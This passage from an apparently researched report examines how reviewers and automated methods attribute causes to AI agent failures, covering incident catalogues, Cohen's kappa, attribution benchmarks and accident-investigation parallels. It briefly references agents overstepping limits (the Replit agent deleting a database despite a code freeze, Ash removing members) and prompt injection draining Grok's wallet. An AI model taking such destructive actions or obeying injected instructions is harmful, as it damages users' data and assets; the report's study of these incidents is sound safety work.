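Some of the gap comes from differences in categories. Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, while the registry would normally count such campaigns as attacks in the wild. But even if all ten had caused harm, adding them to the 72 would lower ROGUE-AI's share only to 76%. The catalogues also cover different years and draw on different sources, and ROGUE-AI includes an incident only if an action the agent chose caused the harm. Most real harm in ROGUE-AI's collection therefore involved no attacker, but this has not been established for agent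 incidents in general.

Kumar and colleagues also assign each record in the registry one of four causal roles. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and the source only drew out a response in two. They marked the role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter. Depending on how one settles these cases, the share of agent actions that involved real harm ranges from 27% to 42%.

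### Do real incidents combine all three mechanisms?

None of the real incidents above clearly combines prompt injection, authority confusion and poor self-knowledge. The Replit and OpenClaw agents misjudged their own state or the effects of their actions, but nobody had injected instructions, and both agents were working for the right person. The theft from Grok's wallet involved prompt injection and authority confusion. The clearest example of all three is Ash's removal of members, which happened in a deliberate test.

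Neither catalogue counts this combination, so other examples may exist. ROGUE-AI gives each incident one cause. The registry allows several, but none of the ten OWASP codes it uses covers an agent that misjudges itself. Public reports also tend to omit the evidence that would reveal such a misjudgment. To find out whether one contributed to the wallet theft, an investigator would need to know whether Grok had any information that its public replies could spend money.

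## Do reviewers agree on the cause?

The people who explained the Replit deletion named different causes, as might be expected given their different information and interests. A fairer test is to give several reviewers the same trace and instructions, then compare their answers. If they often disagree, a chart of primary causes partly depends on who labelled the failures.

### Measuring agreement

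Suppose two reviewers each label 100 incidents as either prompt injection or authority confusion, with these invented results:

| | Reviewer B: injection | Reviewer B: authority confusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: injection | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Reviewer A: authority confusion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 80 incidents. But each of them chose injection 70% of the time, so they would often have matched even if they had ignored the incidents and labelled at random in those proportions. Both would have chosen injection in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and authority confusion in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

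$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Researchers often call anything above 0.8 strong, though the cut-off is only a convention.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the reviewers had agreed on 75 injections and 5 cases of authority confusion, and disagreed on the other 20 with each choosing injection for 10, they would still have matched on 80 incidents. Kappa would be only 0.22, because chance would produce about 75% agreement.

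### Agreement on labels

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of agents fail, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. It reports a kappa of 0.88 for three annotators on 15 traces, one of the highest agreement figures for agent failures.

The annotators' kappa on the first five traces was 0.24. They then rewrote definitions, and merged, split, added and deleted categories until they agreed about those five. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five, an average of 0.88. On two agent systems that weren't used to design the list of categories, it was 0.79.

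Testing the annotators on new traces was right, because it shows that they had not just memorised the answers they had agreed on. But the same three people had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. Some of the improvement may also have come from dropping distinctions that nobody could draw reliably.

Barke and colleagues report a similar kappa, 0.89, among three annotators on 30 failed runs. They settled ambiguous cases with a checklist of yes/no questions for each category. The runs came from the three systems they had used to develop the categories.

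In the ROGUE-AI project, two language models from different companies labelled each incident. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the question, and a third model settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Wang and colleagues later had the third model relabel the 72 incidents with harm in the wild, without showing it the existing labels. It chose the same root cause in 55 of them (76%), for a kappa of 0.70.

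In 66 of the 72 incidents (92%), it matched the existing label on whether there was an attacker, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.68. Most of these incidents had no attacker, so two labellers who always answered "no attacker" would show high agreement without reading any of them.

This check was not fully independent. The relabelling model had also been the arbiter, so it may have repeated some of its own earlier choices. One of the researchers also read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final root cause in all 30. That is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out a disagreement rate of around 10%.

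Models do not always agree this well. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agreement between two models on the type of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task. The comparison included only failures that both models had marked as central and placed at roughly the same point, so the disagreement was about how to classify the same event.

Kumar and colleagues give no agreement figure for the Agent Incident Registry, because their second reviewer saw the first reviewer's labels. Leaving it out was sensible, since the figure would partly measure how willing the second reviewer was to correct a colleague.

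### Agreeing on the factors but not on the primary cause

MAST's annotators recorded which failures a trace contained but did not have to choose the main one. Reviewers can agree on every factor in an incident and still disagree about its primary cause. Suppose two reviewers examine ten incidents like Ash's removals, and both tick prompt injection, authority confusion and poor self-knowledge for each one. One reviewer could still name injection as the primary cause of all ten, while the other names authority confusion.

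A reviewer can mark a factor as present by finding evidence of it in the trace, such as a line of text that the agent obeyed. Choosing the primary factor requires the reviewer to judge what would have happened without it, or who could have prevented it. MAST's 0.88 measures agreement on which factors are present, so it isn't evidence that reviewers would agree on a database's "primary cause" field.

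Reviewers who name different causes are sometimes both right. Wang and colleagues found in their replays that changing either of two things can sharply reduce the same harm, so each reviewer's answer may be supported by an experiment.

### Agreement on the step

Reviewers also have trouble agreeing on where a long run went wrong. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*LongRCA Bench*, 2026) had 22 graduate students label failed runs that averaged 156 steps. For each run, the students named the agent responsible and the earliest decisive error left unrepaired at the end. Across 310 pairs of independent labels, the two students chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time.

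When the students disagreed, they were usually pointing to different errors rather than placing the same error a few steps apart. Counting answers within five steps of each other as a match raises agreement only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of pairs the answers were more than 20 steps apart.

Other teams reported higher agreement. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators reviewing failures by agents that operate a computer's screen agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two annotators, and reports 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The tasks, instructions and lengths of the runs all differed, so these figures don't show which team had the best rule.

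Published datasets usually don't show where reviewers disagreed. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* discussed each case until they were unanimous. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models judged 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The 384 runs with no majority, about a quarter of the total, went to manual review, and every run ended up with a single label.

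Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the step where a run first went off course may not be the "decisive" step in Who&When.

### When several answers are defensible

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement is legitimate. A team of agents can often reach its goal by several routes, and reviewers judge each step against the route they have in mind. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so counts starting with code as a mistake, while another finds it acceptable.

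The benchmark MP-Bench appeared in March 2026 and contains 289 logs. People designed the team of agents in 169 of them, and software assembled it in the other 120. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read every log independently. They marked whether each step had helped cause the failure. For each step that had, they explained why and wrote what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

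Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

These figures show that experts list very different mistakes, but don't measure whether they disagree about the primary cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody asked them to pick the worst. One may have marked more freely than the others. In and colleagues treat a mark by only one expert as a different perspective, but it could also be an error, and they did not rerun the agents to find out.

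MP-Bench accepts a set of answers, ranked by how many experts marked each step. A language model produces its own ranking, and its score depends on how close it comes to the experts' order. Let $g_i$ be the number of experts who marked the step that the model put in position $i$, and let $D$ be the highest total that any ranking could reach. One version of the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

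Suppose three experts marked step 12, two marked step 5 and one marked step 20. A model that ranks the steps 5, 12, 20 scores 0.92. If the benchmark had accepted only step 12 and scored only the model's first choice, the same ranking would have received zero.

With this version of the score, calculated over the first five positions, the best model reached 0.58 on the teams that people designed, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the teams that software assembled, the best model reached 0.81, compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at finding causes than they are.

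That is partly convincing, because a test that gives no credit for a defensible answer is too harsh. But In and colleagues used different logs and newer models than the earlier work and did not score the same answers by both methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from accepting several answers.

### How accurate are automated methods?

The harsher tests are still useful for tracking progress. In 2025, the best results in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Newer methods organise the evidence before asking a model for a verdict:

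- AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, writes rules that the run should obey, such as that the number of products an agent reports must match the tool's output. It then gives a model a list of the violations.
- FALAT, which Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, introduced in June, works out how the task should go without looking at the agents' intermediate steps. It then traces which steps depended on which, and asks a model whether correcting a suspect step would have rescued the run.
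- RCTA, from the LongRCA Bench team, retrieves suspicious records from a long log and compares them with earlier instructions, to see whether an agent made an error or inherited it.

| Method | Test set | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When, 184 runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentRx | Cloud incidents, 42 runs | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| AgentRx | Retail tasks, 39 runs | 66.7% | 42.7% |
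| AgentRx | Magentic-One, 44 runs | 71.2% | 36.4% |
| FALAT | Who&When, teams assembled by software, 126 runs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT | Who&When, teams designed by people, 58 runs | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| RCTA | LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The test set matters at least as much as the method. The cloud incidents had a median of three steps, so even a guess would often have been right. When LongRCA Bench tested FALAT on much longer runs, with a different language model, FALAT found the exact step in only 2.8% of them. RCTA identified the right agent 51.1% of the time, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources would have been right 40.3% of the time.

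Human disagreement also makes these scores harder to interpret. Two students chose the same step in only 40.3% of their pairs, so some of RCTA's "wrong" answers may be answers a competent person would have given. Experts settled the students' disagreements before anyone scored the methods, but some rejected answers may still be reasonable.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that repeatedly asks a model to doubt its diagnosis and look for evidence it has not read. The test used 50 failed runs with very long records (a median of 286,000 tokens). The method raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed diagnoses, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply asking the model to reconsider raised it to 0.479.

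The extra search did not always help. GPT-5.5 improved just as much when it only reconsidered its answer. On the short Who&When runs, where it had little evidence left to read, more searching lowered its score from 0.516 to 0.437, perhaps because it abandoned correct answers after being challenged repeatedly.

Taking a majority vote did not help either. On another set of 148 runs, Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 with one attempt and 0.430 when Raj and colleagues took the majority answer from four attempts.

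### What accident investigators find

Aviation researchers have studied agreement for much longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a coding scheme based on Reason's Swiss-cheese model. Its categories run from a pilot's unsafe acts up to decisions by the organisation. In *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels* (2006), Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris report on 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, which two people coded independently. The coders agreed in 72% to 96% of cases, depending on the category, and kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. Like MAST's annotators, they recorded which factors were present, not which one mattered most.

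In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015), Tara Cohen, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell reviewed 14 papers with reliability data. Most reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher when coders had more training and kept to the original categories. Wiegmann and Shappell created the system, known as HFACS, so they had an interest in the answer. In *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (2010), Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock had air traffic controllers code incidents with an Australian military version, and concluded that it was unreliable at the most detailed level.

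Reviewers who use the same system can also agree closely and still all miss causes that the system leaves out. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight accident investigation manuals for *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Every manual was based on the assumption that accidents develop through a chain of causes, with hidden weaknesses along the way. They argued that investigators find the kinds of cause their manual tells them to look for, and that organisations then fix what the investigators found. They compared the manuals but did not have people investigate the same accident with different ones, so the study shows how a manual could influence an investigation but not how much it does.

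LiveGeo's list allows only mistakes by the agent. Two reviewers using a list like this could likewise agree perfectly about Ash, but neither could record that Chris left the channel open.

People also tend to judge an outcome as more likely once they know it happened, which is called hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had students read a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the British, on average, a 34% chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put the chance at 57%. A reviewer who knows that Ash removed people may likewise think the danger was obvious as soon as Ash agreed to write a constitution with Negev.

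Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

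These biases can increase agreement. Knowing the outcome may push two reviewers towards the same conclusion, which would raise their kappa even if the conclusion is wrong. The tendency to blame whoever broke a rule, described earlier, could have the same effect.

### Agreement can rise without accuracy

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to measure how its chance of success changed. Four language models then marked the first mistake in each run without seeing those results, and the researchers compared the models' labels with the measurements.

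Two closely related judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, agreed on 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 agreed on only 21. The GPT-6 judges' higher agreement probably reflects their similarity rather than their accuracy. Ten of the runs were successful ones included as a check, and each GPT-6 judge marked a mistake in eight of them. On the failed runs, about two thirds of each of these judges' labels fell on steps where the agent's measured chance of success did not drop.

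A human annotator and a Claude model each labelled 30 of the failed runs and chose the same answer in 15. They were much better at not blaming any step in successful runs. Among the steps they blamed that were then tested, the chance of success did not drop at five of the human's ten or at nine of Claude's twelve.

Some of those labels may be correct despite these results. Shen and colleagues measured each step against what the same agent usually does. If an agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so the misreading causes no drop. Correcting it might still save the run. But the experiment does show that a label on which two judges agree may be a poor place to restart the agent, because runs restarted at the judges' labels did not do better.

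A written tie-break rule can also raise agreement without revealing anything new about the incidents. Suppose 40 incidents involve both prompt injection and authority confusion, and two reviewers who choose freely name the same primary cause in 22. If the team adds a rule that injection is always primary, the reviewers will agree on all 40. An arbitrary rule, such as choosing the cause that comes first alphabetically, would have the same effect.

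Such a rule is still useful because it makes counts from different months comparable. ROGUE-AI's rule is to prefer the cause closest to the agent's decision, and Wang and colleagues publish it so that readers know what the counts mean. But a high kappa is not evidence that the closest cause is the one that mattered.

### How a team can test its own rule

A team that labels its own incidents can run a similar test with two reviewers:

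1. Write down the rule, including the harm to explain, the party under review and the purpose of the label.
2. Choose about 50 past incidents that nobody used when writing the rule.
3. Give both reviewers the same traces and records, but hide each other's answers, the agent's later explanation and any cause the company has already announced. Where possible, also hide how serious the damage was.
4. Have each reviewer mark every factor as present, absent or unknown, and only then name a primary cause.
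5. Calculate agreement separately for each factor and for the primary cause.
6. Record the reason for every disagreement before anyone changes a label.
7. Revise the rule and test it on new incidents.

Reviewing fifty incidents gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If reviewers use three equally common labels and agree on 75% of incidents, kappa is about 0.63, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18. With 200 incidents, the margin falls to about 0.09.

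The disagreement log is more useful than the kappa, because it shows what to repair. The labels in this example are invented, but the incidents are real:

| Incident | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Why they differed | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's emails to Flux | Prompt injection | Missing approval step | A reviewed the agent and B reviewed the deployment | Name the party under review in the rule |
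| Yue's deleted emails | Lost instruction | No working way to stop the agent | A explained the first deletion and B explained why so many followed | Define the harm more narrowly |
| Replit deletion | Broken code freeze | Shared database | A described the agent's mistake and B chose what to fix | State the purpose of the label |
| Ash's removals | Prompt injection | Authority confusion | Both answers fit the rule and the trace | Keep both labels and run a replay |

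Clearer instructions should settle the first three disagreements. In the last, the reviewers understand the rule but still disagree, so a tie-break would only hide the uncertainty.

The team should also check a sample of labels against replays. It could replay ten incidents that it can rebuild, removing each reviewer's chosen factor in turn, and see which removal lowers the harm rate more. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 60% of incidents under the old rule and 90% under the new one, but each rule picked the factor with the larger effect in six of the ten incidents. The new rule would have made the labels more consistent but not more accurate, and the team should say so wherever it publishes the counts.
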